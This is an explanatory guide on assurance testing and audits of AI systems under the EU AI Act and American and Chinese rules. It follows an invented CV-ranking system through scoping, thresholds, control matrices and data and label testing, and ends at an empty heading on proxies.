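# Assurance testing of AI systems for regulatory compliance: controls, audits and common failures from design to retirement

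## What assurance testing is, and which laws call for it

Assurance testing produces evidence about an AI system and the organisation behind it, so that someone else can judge whether a claim about the system is true. Assurance itself means evaluating that evidence and stating how far it supports the claim. Most of the vocabulary comes from older fields, chiefly financial audit, product safety and bank supervision. The European Union, several American states and China now have laws that call for some form of assurance testing for AI, but the duty falls on different people and the same terms have different meanings across these laws.

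### One claim and what could support it

The sections below use the invented example of a company that builds a system to read CVs and rank job applicants, and sells it to employers in the EU and New York City. The company says that "this CV-ranking system meets the law." Nobody can test that claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify which law, which version of the system or which intended use.

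A test would add a measurement. Suppose the company runs 10,000 CVs through the ranker twice, changing only the first names between runs, and 3% of applicants move by more than five places. This result applies only to that version of the ranker and that set of CVs. To decide whether the ranker passes, the company needs a criterion, which is a measurable condition it set before the test. If the criterion allows at most 1% of applicants to move that far, the ranker fails.

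An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion, for which a named person is accountable. An auditor would look at the name-swapping result and also ask whether the 10,000 CVs resembled those of real applicants, whether the company tested the version it sells, and whether anyone acted on the failure.

Certification adds an independent body's written statement that something meets a published standard. Many certificates cover a management system, which is an organisation's documented policies, roles and procedures for an area such as quality or AI, so the invented company could hold one even if its ranker systematically put women below equally qualified men.

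A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it goes on the market. In the EU, permission to sell depends on this assessment. For the ranker, it would draw on the test results, the risk records and the technical documentation (the file an assessor uses to judge a system), and it would end with the company signing a declaration. Some assessments involve an outside assessor, but for hiring systems the company carries out the assessment itself.

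### Checking the system and checking the people around it

Engineers separate verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it works for its intended use. The invented ranker would pass verification if its specification said "rank applicants by their resemblance to past hires" and the software did exactly that. It would still fail validation if those past hires were good at interviews but poor at the job, because it would favor applicants who resemble poor employees.

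The meaning of "validation" varies by field. In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other American bank regulators, validation includes reviewing the model's design, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it for as long as the bank uses it. A bank's validation report may therefore contain a lot that an engineer would call verification.

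A control is a rule, step or technical measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. Much of what keeps a system lawful is outside the software. For example, an employer using the invented ranker might require a recruiter to read every CV in the bottom fifth before rejecting anyone. An assurance tester would check that control by sampling rejected applicants and looking for proof that a recruiter opened each file. This test doesn't measure how well the model ranks applicants.

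Who does the checking also matters. In a first-party assessment the maker examines its own system, in a second-party assessment a customer or other interested party does so, and in a third-party assessment an independent body does. Sources differ on how independent that body must be. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would admit colleagues from another department, though the paper elsewhere contrasts third-party work with internal governance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text (the version before enactment), is stricter and requires that neither the auditor nor the party it audits have a financial interest in the other.

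### Whether an audit is part of assurance

Writers disagree about how assurance differs from auditing. Kim and colleagues borrow a distinction from business accounting, where an audit verifies a firm's records and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. For AI, they use "audit" to mean checking outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find problems, and "assurance" to mean work that also examines processes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims to help the developer improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance, including evaluations that run from first design to deployment.

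The gap is smaller than it sounds, since Kim and colleagues also treat audits as one major element of assurance. Legislators have not adopted the narrow sense of "audit". The report of an Illinois "audit" must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which are part of process, whereas a New York City "bias audit" is a calculation on outcomes. It seems more useful to treat an audit as one way of producing assurance, and to ask in each case what the auditor examined.

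### Evidence at each stage of a system's life

Kim and colleagues argue for assessing a system more than once because problems are usually easier and cheaper to fix early. A second reason is that some evidence exists only if somebody records it at the time. A tester can measure the invented ranker's error rate a year after release, but can hardly reconstruct why the company dropped a third of the training CVs.

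| Stage | Main question | Evidence produced |
|---|---|---|
| Design | What is the system for, whom could it harm, and which rules apply? | Statement of intended purpose, risk assessment, criteria with thresholds |
| Data | Are the data lawful, relevant and representative of the people concerned? | Records of sources, selection, labelling, known gaps and bias checks |
| Development | Does each version do what the specification says? | Test results by version, reasons for design choices, list of known faults |
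| Release | Does the finished system work for its intended use, and may it go on sale? | Validation report, technical documentation, signed declaration where the law requires one |
| Operation | Does it still work, and do people follow the controls? | Monitoring logs, complaints, incident reports, audit reports |
| Change | Does an update undermine the earlier evidence? | Change record, decision on what to retest, new results |
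| Retirement | Who still depends on the system, and which records must survive it? | Shutdown plan, proof of data deletion, archived documentation |

The stages overlap in practice. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate a model before first using it, but accepts that an urgent business need may require using it sooner. The bank should then tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Retirement gets the least attention, but duties can continue after it. For example, the engrossed Illinois text requires developers to keep the full audit report for five years after a model leaves service.

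### The legal map

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it professionally. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. These are either systems for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, or AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Any outside assessor the Act requires must be a notified body, which is an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for the task.

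| Regime | Who must act | What they must test or show | Is an outsider required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the provider; the deployer has duties during use | Risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight, records | Only for some biometric systems, and for products where the product's own law requires it |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies using automated hiring tools | Differences in selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Yes, an independent auditor |
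| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (2026) | Developers of the most capable models with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own published safety framework | Yes, every year from 1 January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Auditors, verification organisations and a state agency | The assessors' expertise, methods and independence | No duty on developers to hire one |
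| China, interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Providers of public services that can sway public opinion | Training data, generated content and safety measures | No, but the provider must file with the authorities |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 (2026) | Banks, chiefly those with assets above $30 billion | Model design, results against real outcomes, continuing performance | No, and the guidance is not binding |
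| EU medical-device law | The manufacturer | Safety and clinical performance, joined in August 2028 by AI Act requirements | Yes, a notified body, except for most of the lowest-risk devices |

The invented company appears in two rows, in different roles. In the EU it is the provider and has the main duties. In New York City the duty falls on its customers, the employers, who will probably need the company's data to meet it. As of December 2026, the New York customers already need a bias audit, but the EU's high-risk requirements do not yet apply to the ranker.

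Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits of frontier AI developers. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York State has an equivalent requirement. California has started with the assessors instead. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits that the law covers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises a companion law under which a state agency designates "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of that law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

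China's measures cover chatbots and similar services offered to the public. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm. The provider can run the assessment itself or commission one, and the authorities then review the filing. Unlike the testing in the European and American rows, this testing also covers whether the service produces politically forbidden content.

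Bank supervision is the oldest model for much of this. The Federal Reserve's guidance of April 2026, which replaced a letter from 2011, centers on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have the standing to get them fixed. Internal audit judges whether that process is rigorous but does not repeat the validation. Under the guidance, banks should also validate models they buy, even when the vendor withholds code or data. But the guidance creates no enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, only for breaking the law or for unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are too new and changing too fast.

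Outside review of medical devices before sale was normal long before AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration itself reviews most devices of moderate or high risk. In the EU, notified bodies do this work, and the AI Act builds on the existing procedure instead of adding a second one.

### Why the EU dates moved

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. Those for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed both deadlines. Listed uses, including the invented CV ranker, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

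The main reason was that the standards for complying with the Act were not ready, and member states were behind in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements. The Act states many requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards made at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. In August 2026 the invented company would have had a legal duty but no agreed way to show that it had met it, and in some countries there would have been no authority to ask.

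The Commission first proposed a more flexible timetable, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The requirements for listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and those for products after twelve months, with the present dates as the latest possible. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the dates linked to standards, while the technology association CCIA Europe wanted them fixed. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save between €68 million and €204 million, but it carried out no separate impact assessment, so the figure deserves some caution.

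Legislators chose fixed dates, so the requirements will apply on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards exist by then. This is a risk for anyone who plans to wait for the standards. The amending regulation says only that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are in place in time.

Systems already on sale are treated more leniently. If the invented company lawfully sells its first copy in the EU in October 2027, it can keep selling the same design after December without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it makes a significant change to the design. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes the trigger as substantial modification, but the European Union's text uses the phrase "significant changes in their designs", and the Act defines "substantial modification" separately. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then leave the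 design alone. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

The amendment moves AI in machinery from the main set of rules to the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For most other regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well, so that manufacturers need not meet overlapping requirements.

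Some of the amendment already applies. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. A provider can hardly rule this out without testing. Providers could already use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, and the amendment now lets deployers do so too. An employer could therefore check the invented ranker's results by ethnic group, provided that this is strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate, and the employer deletes the data afterwards.

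## Deciding what must be tested and what counts as passing

Before testing for compliance, an organisation has to establish which of its AI systems the law covers, what the law requires of each, and what result counts as a pass. This is called scoping. The organisation lists its systems, defines the purpose of each, determines its own legal role, classifies the system, lists the resulting duties and turns each duty into a criterion. The order matters because a system's purpose decides its classification, and the duties depend on both the classification and the organisation's role.

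### Listing the systems and their uses

For each system, an inventory should record the version, the supplier, the person responsible, what staff use it for and whom its output affects. AI features inside bought software are harder to find than systems the organisation built itself, because a supplier can add one in an update without a new contract. For example, an employer's personnel software might start suggesting "best matches" for a vacancy without the legal department knowing. Purchase records and release notes help, but inventories are often incomplete, so somebody should also ask the people who use the software.

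The AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, so some automated systems do not belong on the list. A filter that uses a rule written by a person to reject applicants without a driving licence probably falls outside that definition.

Listing uses is safer than listing products. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot can both polish a job advertisement and rank applicants, but only the ranking is clearly a high-risk use. The inventory should also show which systems feed each other. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), several AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that work together. The company in the invented CV-ranking example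 therefore couldn't avoid the rules by splitting its ranker into separate modules for reading CVs, scoring them and sorting the scores.

### Fixing the intended purpose

The amended AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines "performance" as the system's ability to achieve that purpose, so nobody can say what accuracy means for a system until its purpose is fixed. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

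Suppose the invented company writes: "The system ranks applicants for advertised office jobs by how well their CVs match the employer's written requirements, so that a recruiter can decide whom to interview." A tester then knows which CVs to collect, what a good ranking looks like and who acts on it. Choosing staff for promotion is outside this purpose. The company still has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter who rejects everyone below tenth place without opening their CVs.

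If a provider's materials present a system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the system as high-risk. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show recruiters using the product.

### Working out who is the provider

The invented company is the ranker's provider, and the employers who use the ranker are deployers. An employer that built a ranker for its own hiring and put it into service under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

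Roles can also change after a sale. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer or another third party can take on a provider's duties in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which then remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

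The last of these is important for general-purpose assistants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that an employer that uses one to rank applicants may take on a provider's duties, because the employer has decided what the tool is for. Under the Commission's draft, however, the assistant's vendor may be the provider of a high-risk system if it marketed the product for every purpose. Responsibility therefore depends partly on how the vendor describes the product. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of these cases.

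The original provider normally has to help whoever takes over its role. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing. An original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a restriction could take on all of a provider's duties with very little of the evidence it needs to meet them.

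### Classifying the system

AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component, and the product requires third-party conformity assessment.

The amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies only if it has a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or non-safety quality control is therefore excluded unless its failure would create such a danger. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally be outside the definition, but it would be covered if a fault could make the lift move with its doors open. A manufacturer that relies on the narrower definition should analyse what happens when the software fails and keep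 a record of the analysis. The amendment also excludes products that need outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as harmless radio interference.

For other systems, classification depends on the uses that the Act lists in Annex III, under eight areas that include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. To be high-risk, a system must have one of the listed uses, such as recruiting or selecting people, and not just a connection to one of the areas. Keeping a human in charge doesn't change the classification. In an example from the European Commission, a tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking.

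These guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December. The final version won't be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An organisation that classifies a system now should record which version of the guidelines it used and recheck the classification when the final text appears.

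### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still escape high-risk status if it doesn't materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) allows this where the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
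- prepares for an assessment without making one.

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as reliability or performance at work. The invented ranker does exactly this. It would fail on other grounds too, since the Commission says that giving a score or rank is more than a narrow procedural task. The Commission's examples from recruitment show where it would draw the line:

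| Tool | Draft classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants' written answers and ranks them | High-risk | The score materially influences who gets an interview |
| Combines background checks into a risk score | High-risk | It profiles applicants |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters search | Exempt | It does a limited task and doesn't judge applicants |
| Checks a professional licence against an official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
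| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised records | Exempt | It doesn't affect current applicants |
| Helps applicants improve their own CVs | Not a listed use | The applicant controls it, outside the selection process |

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and no authority approves the decision beforehand. But the provider must document its assessment before release, and the Commission expects the document to cover the intended purpose, the listed use that applies, the condition the system meets, and why the system does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty. Buyers can consult the database, so an employer offered an "exempt" screening tool can check whether the vendor has registered it. Authorities can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified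 a system to avoid the rules.

### Turning duties into criteria

Classification produces a list of duties, which for the invented company include managing risks, governing data, keeping records, making human oversight possible, achieving appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and running a quality management system. For each duty, a useful list gives the article, the responsible party and the date it starts to apply. It also separates duties that the law combines in one sentence. For example, Article 15 puts accuracy and resistance to attack together, but they need separate tests.

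Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, so testing needs a more definite criterion. AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, points out that the Act doesn't clearly define the three terms in the guide's title. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which leaves providers to choose their own in the meantime. Providers must then state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

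One response is to turn the article into yes-or-no questions. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, covers whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. The answers are easy to audit, and a provider that has done nothing would fail. But a ranker that is wrong half the time would pass if its provider documented that error rate, so this kind of checklist also needs thresholds.

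Choosing what to measure is harder than setting the passing threshold. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) discusses the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica compared how often the tool wrongly flagged defendants of different races as likely to reoffend, and argued that it was biased against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated about the same risk of reoffending in each racial group. The two sides reached opposite conclusions because they used different criteria for fairness.

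The same could happen with the invented ranker. Suppose it recommends 500 men, of whom 400 are suitable, and 100 women, of whom 80 are suitable. Its recommendations are right 80% of the time for both sexes, but if the applicants included 500 suitable men and 200 suitable women, it has missed 20% of the suitable men and 60% of the suitable women. A tester can't tell from "The system must be fair" which of these rates to compare, so the company has to decide beforehand and give its reasons.

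### What can justify a threshold

The invented company sets its accuracy criterion at 90% agreement with a panel of recruiters. Three recruiters read each CV and decide by majority whether the applicant deserves an interview. The ranker scores each CV and recommends an interview if the score is above a fixed cut-off. Agreement is the share of CVs for which the ranker's recommendation matches the panel's majority decision.

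The company could defend the 90% by comparing it with current human performance. It could ask a fourth recruiter to judge the same CVs. If that recruiter agreed with the panel on 90% of them, a ranker that did equally well would be about as close to the panel as another professional. But recruiters may share a prejudice, and a ranker that copied it would score well. Agreement with the panel also doesn't show that the chosen applicants would be good at the job.

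A threshold should also reflect the harm that each type of error causes. The Act itself defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal paper, proposes adjusting controls to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. For the ranker, wrongly turning away a suitable applicant seems worse than giving a recruiter one unnecessary CV to read. Suppose the company considers it five times as bad, and compares two versions on 1,000 CVs:

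| | Suitable applicants missed | Unsuitable applicants recommended | Agreement with panel | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 80 | 20 | 90% | 80 × 5 + 20 = 420 |
| Version B | 30 | 90 | 88% | 30 × 5 + 90 = 240 |

Version A passes the 90% criterion and version B fails, although B does much less harm by the company's own estimate. Overall accuracy can be even more misleading when few applicants are suitable. If the panel would interview only 100 of 1,000 applicants, a ranker that recommended nobody would agree with the panel on 900 CVs and pass. The company therefore needs a separate limit on how many suitable applicants the ranker may miss.

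The company can also compare its system with the state of the art. If competing rankers reach 95% on similar CVs, 90% is hard to call appropriate without a good reason, such as a safer balance of errors. This comparison is often weak because vendors test on different data and publish their best figures. It also goes out of date quickly, so the company should record when it made the comparison and repeat it for major new versions.

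A threshold would be easiest to justify by citing a recognised standard, but there is little to cite yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Even a standard on accuracy might prescribe how to measure it but let the provider set the threshold. Until a standard sets one, the strongest case for a threshold probably combines a comparison with human performance and an explicit judgment about harm.

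### A control matrix for the CV ranker

A control matrix links each duty to the risk behind it, the control that reduces the risk, and the test that shows whether the control works. The invented company's matrix might look like the one below. The duties in the left-hand column come from the Act, but the company chose all the numbers.

| Legal duty | Risk | Control | Test | Threshold | Evidence | Owner |
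|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The ranker misjudges applicants | No release without a passed accuracy test | Compare recommendations with the panel's on 1,000 CVs not used in training | At least 90% agreement | Panel decisions, test report | Head of data science |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Suitable applicants get no interview | Cut-off score set to limit missed applicants | Count applicants whom the panel would interview but the ranker would not | At most 10% of those the panel would interview | List of missed applicants, with causes | Product manager |
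| Bias detection and correction (Article 10) | Names affect the ranking | Software removes names and email addresses before scoring | Change only the first names on 10,000 CVs | At most 1% of applicants move more than five places | Both sets of rankings | Data manager |
| Robustness (Article 15) | An unusual layout lowers a score | Software converts every CV to one format | Put 500 CVs into five layouts each | Recommendation changes for at most 2% of CVs | Converted files, scores | Engineering manager |
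| Human oversight (Article 14) | Recruiters reject people unseen | Software blocks rejection in the bottom fifth until a recruiter opens the CV | Attempt 200 rejections without opening the CV | Software blocks all 200 | Screen recordings, logs | Product manager |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Nobody can explain a past ranking | Software logs the version, input, score and recruiter's action | Reconstruct 100 past rankings from the logs | All 100 match | Logs, reconstructed rankings | Engineering manager |

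Both versions in the earlier comparison would fail this matrix. If the panel would interview 400 of the 1,000 applicants, version A misses 20% of those 400, which is over the limit. Version B misses only 7.5% but does not meet the agreement requirement. The company would have to improve the ranker before release.

The matrix also makes the limits of a test easier to see. For instance, the oversight test shows that a recruiter must open a CV, but not that anyone reads it. A real matrix should name a person rather than a department in the last column, so that someone is accountable for a missed deadline. It should also state who can stop the release after a failure and who can accept an exception. Whether 1,000 CVs are enough to establish 90% agreement is a statistical question for the test plan.

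### How scoping goes wrong

A provider may describe the purpose too narrowly. If the invented company called its product a "CV organiser" in the technical documentation, it might claim the Article 6(3) exemption and skip most of the tests. A sales brochure promising "your top five candidates" would contradict that description, so an assessor should compare the documentation with the brochure, the contracts and the help pages. A narrow description can also distort the tests of a correctly classified system. If the company tests only CVs for office jobs while its customers use the ranker to hire nurses, the 90% figure does not apply to nurses. An assessor could find this mismatch by checking the job titles in the usage logs.

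Deployers can become providers without noticing. An employer could take on the provider's duties by putting its own logo on the ranker and offering it to its subsidiaries, or by retraining it on ten years of its own hiring decisions, if the retraining amounts to a substantial modification. The warning signs are a product name that doesn't match the one in the supplier's declaration, a model version that the supplier doesn't recognise, and a contract under which each side assumes that the other holds the technical documentation. It is best to catch this beforehand by asking the supplier whether its conformity assessment covers the change.

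Thresholds chosen after the results are known can make almost any system pass. Suppose the ranker reaches 88% and the company then decides that 85% was the appropriate threshold. Version histories and a threshold just below the measured result both reveal this. Switching to another measure has the same effect and is harder to spot. If a poor ranker has a one-in-five chance of passing on any single measure, and the company can choose among five independent measures afterwards, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

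Sometimes a threshold needs to change, for example because the recruiters on the panel agree with each other less than the company expected. The company should then keep the failed result on file, write down why the threshold is changing, have someone outside the development team approve the change, and run the test again on new CVs.

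## Tests of design and data during development

An organisation needs a working system to test most of the controls in a control matrix, but it can test the system's design and data much earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix. It can check whether somebody has considered the serious risks, whether each risk has a corresponding test, and whether the data are lawful, representative and correctly labelled.

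### The design gate

A gate is a point at which a named person decides whether the work continues or stops. The main document at the design gate is the risk assessment. Article 9 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate these risks for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, then act on them. It should first reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers the information and training they need. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

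The invented CV ranker might give low scores to parents who took three years off work. To reduce this risk, the company could stop the software from calculating gaps between jobs, have recruiters review low-ranked CVs that contain gaps, or warn employers in the instructions. If the warning is the only measure, an assessor should ask why the company didn't change the design. Neither the Act nor CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) specifies how much remaining risk is acceptable. The standard leaves providers to set their own objective criteria.

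Traceability means that an assessor can follow each risk to a control and a test, and each test back to a risk. The simplest method is to number each risk and use that number in every later document. Suppose the invented company lists 24 risks and passes 31 tests, but none of the tests covers five of the risks. The passes are then no evidence about those five. If several tests didn't trace back to any risk, that would suggest the team tested what was easy to measure.

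The provider must also write the test plan before there are any results. Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand, so choosing them afterwards is a legal problem as well as bad practice. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that switching the metric changed how models ranked on 31% of 2,047 datasets. A good plan is dated and fixes the metric, threshold, test data, sample size, rules for excluding CVs and number of attempts. Somebody outside the development team keeps a copy.

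The plan should also include the required confidence level. With 1,000 CVs, a measured agreement of 90% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the hypothetical company wants 95% confidence that the true figure is at least 90%, the ranker has to match the panel on about 916 CVs, not 900.

| Gate | What an assessor asks to see | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Intended purpose, risk assessment, links from risks to tests, dated test plan | A serious risk has no control or no test |
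| Data | Source records, comparison with expected applicants, labelling instructions, agreement results | Nobody can say where some records came from |
| Training | Log of experiments, proxy tests, proof that training and test data are separate | Somebody used the test data to choose a model |
| Handover to final testing | Frozen version, list of open faults, updated risk assessment | The version is not the one in the test plan |

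For recruitment systems, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, offer a much longer list of 94 requirements and 488 questions. They wrote it with a bank's developers and compliance staff but have not yet studied how well it works in use. The list still cites Article 10(5) on sensitive data, which the 2026 amendment replaced with Article 4a.

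### Where the data came from

Article 10 requires providers' data governance to cover where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. Suppose the invented company trains its ranker on 60,000 old job applications that its customers received. The applicants sent their CVs to get a particular job, so the company needs a legal basis for the new use under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It also has to explain why that use is compatible with the original purpose or otherwise permitted.

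A tester can pick 50 of the 60,000 training records at random and ask for the source, date, original purpose and legal basis of each. If four have no recorded source, the same is probably true of thousands in the full set. The tester can also search every copy of the training set for the data of a few people who asked the company to delete it. AESIA's *Guía de datos y gobernanza de datos* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends also checking whether anyone could recover deleted data from the trained system. The results belong in the technical documentation, which must describe how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned its training data.

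### Whether the data fit the place and the people

Under Article 10, data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Under Article 42(1), a system is presumed to meet this last requirement if the provider has trained and tested it on data that reflect that setting. The provider still has to show that the data reflect it. The presumption doesn't cover the rest of Article 10, so biased hiring decisions, for example, are still a problem as training data even if they come from the country where the system will be used.

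The basic test compares the data with the people the system will assess. If most of the invented company's training CVs are German and half its customers are Spanish, the ranker may misread Spanish qualifications. The company should compare its training CVs with recent applications to its customers by country, language, occupation, age and career stage.

The number of people in each group matters as well as their share. Suppose 15% of real applicants are over 55, but only 40 of the 1,000 test CVs come from this group. A 90% agreement rate measured on those 40 CVs would have a margin of error of about nine points, which is too wide to show that the ranker works for older applicants. The company could collect more CVs from this group and report its results separately.

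### Whether the labels are reliable

A label is the answer that a model learns to reproduce, such as "interview" or "reject". To test the labels, two people can label the same records without seeing each other's answers. Suppose two recruiters do this for 200 CVs in a first round:

| | Second recruiter: interview | Second recruiter: reject |
|---|---|---|
| **First recruiter: interview** | 40 | 20 |
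| **First recruiter: reject** | 20 | 120 |

They agree on 160 CVs, or 80%. But some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each recruiter chose "interview" for 30% of the CVs, so two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the recruiters achieved:

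κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one widely used scale, 0.52 is "moderate", though the scale's bands are arbitrary and the Act sets no minimum. Raw agreement, like overall accuracy, misleads when one answer is rare. If each recruiter chose only 20 CVs for interview and their choices never overlapped, they would still agree on 80% of the CVs, but kappa would be −0.11.

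The company should then read the 40 disputed CVs. Perhaps one recruiter rejected everyone without a degree, and the instructions said nothing about degrees. After the company rewrites the instructions, the recruiters should label new CVs, because they would remember the old ones.

Who labels the data also matters. In an example about staff promotions, AESIA suggests that data scientists could label the records after agreeing criteria with the personnel department. For CVs, recruiters who know the job seem a better choice. Punzi and colleagues propose that the provider record the annotators' expertise, whether they work for the organisation, and whether they bring varied perspectives.

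### When past decisions are the labels

The invented company uses its customers' past decisions instead of 60,000 fresh labels, so the ranker learns which candidates employers used to prefer. AESIA describes the same problem in a system trained on management careers from 1900 to 2000, which might recommend only men for promotion. An ordinary check for errors wouldn't find this problem, because the records are accurate.

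A blind relabelling test could reveal bias in the past hiring decisions used to train a system that ranks applicants. Suppose two recruiters review a sample of old applications with the names, photographs and outcomes removed, and judge 100 men and 100 women suitable. The records show that employers interviewed 70 of those men but only 50 of the women. A ranker that reproduced those decisions perfectly would turn away half the suitable women, yet score 100% on any test that used the same decisions as correct answers. The test data therefore need independent labels, even if the training data don't have them.

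Job performance is an imperfect label too, because the company knows it only for people whom employers hired, and managers' ratings can be biased. The company could instead train on a smaller set of blind judgments, or give more weight to records from groups that past employers overlooked. It would then have to test whether the change helped. It should also keep the ranker's shortlists out of later training data, because Article 10 mentions bias that arises when a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

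### Proxies for protected traits

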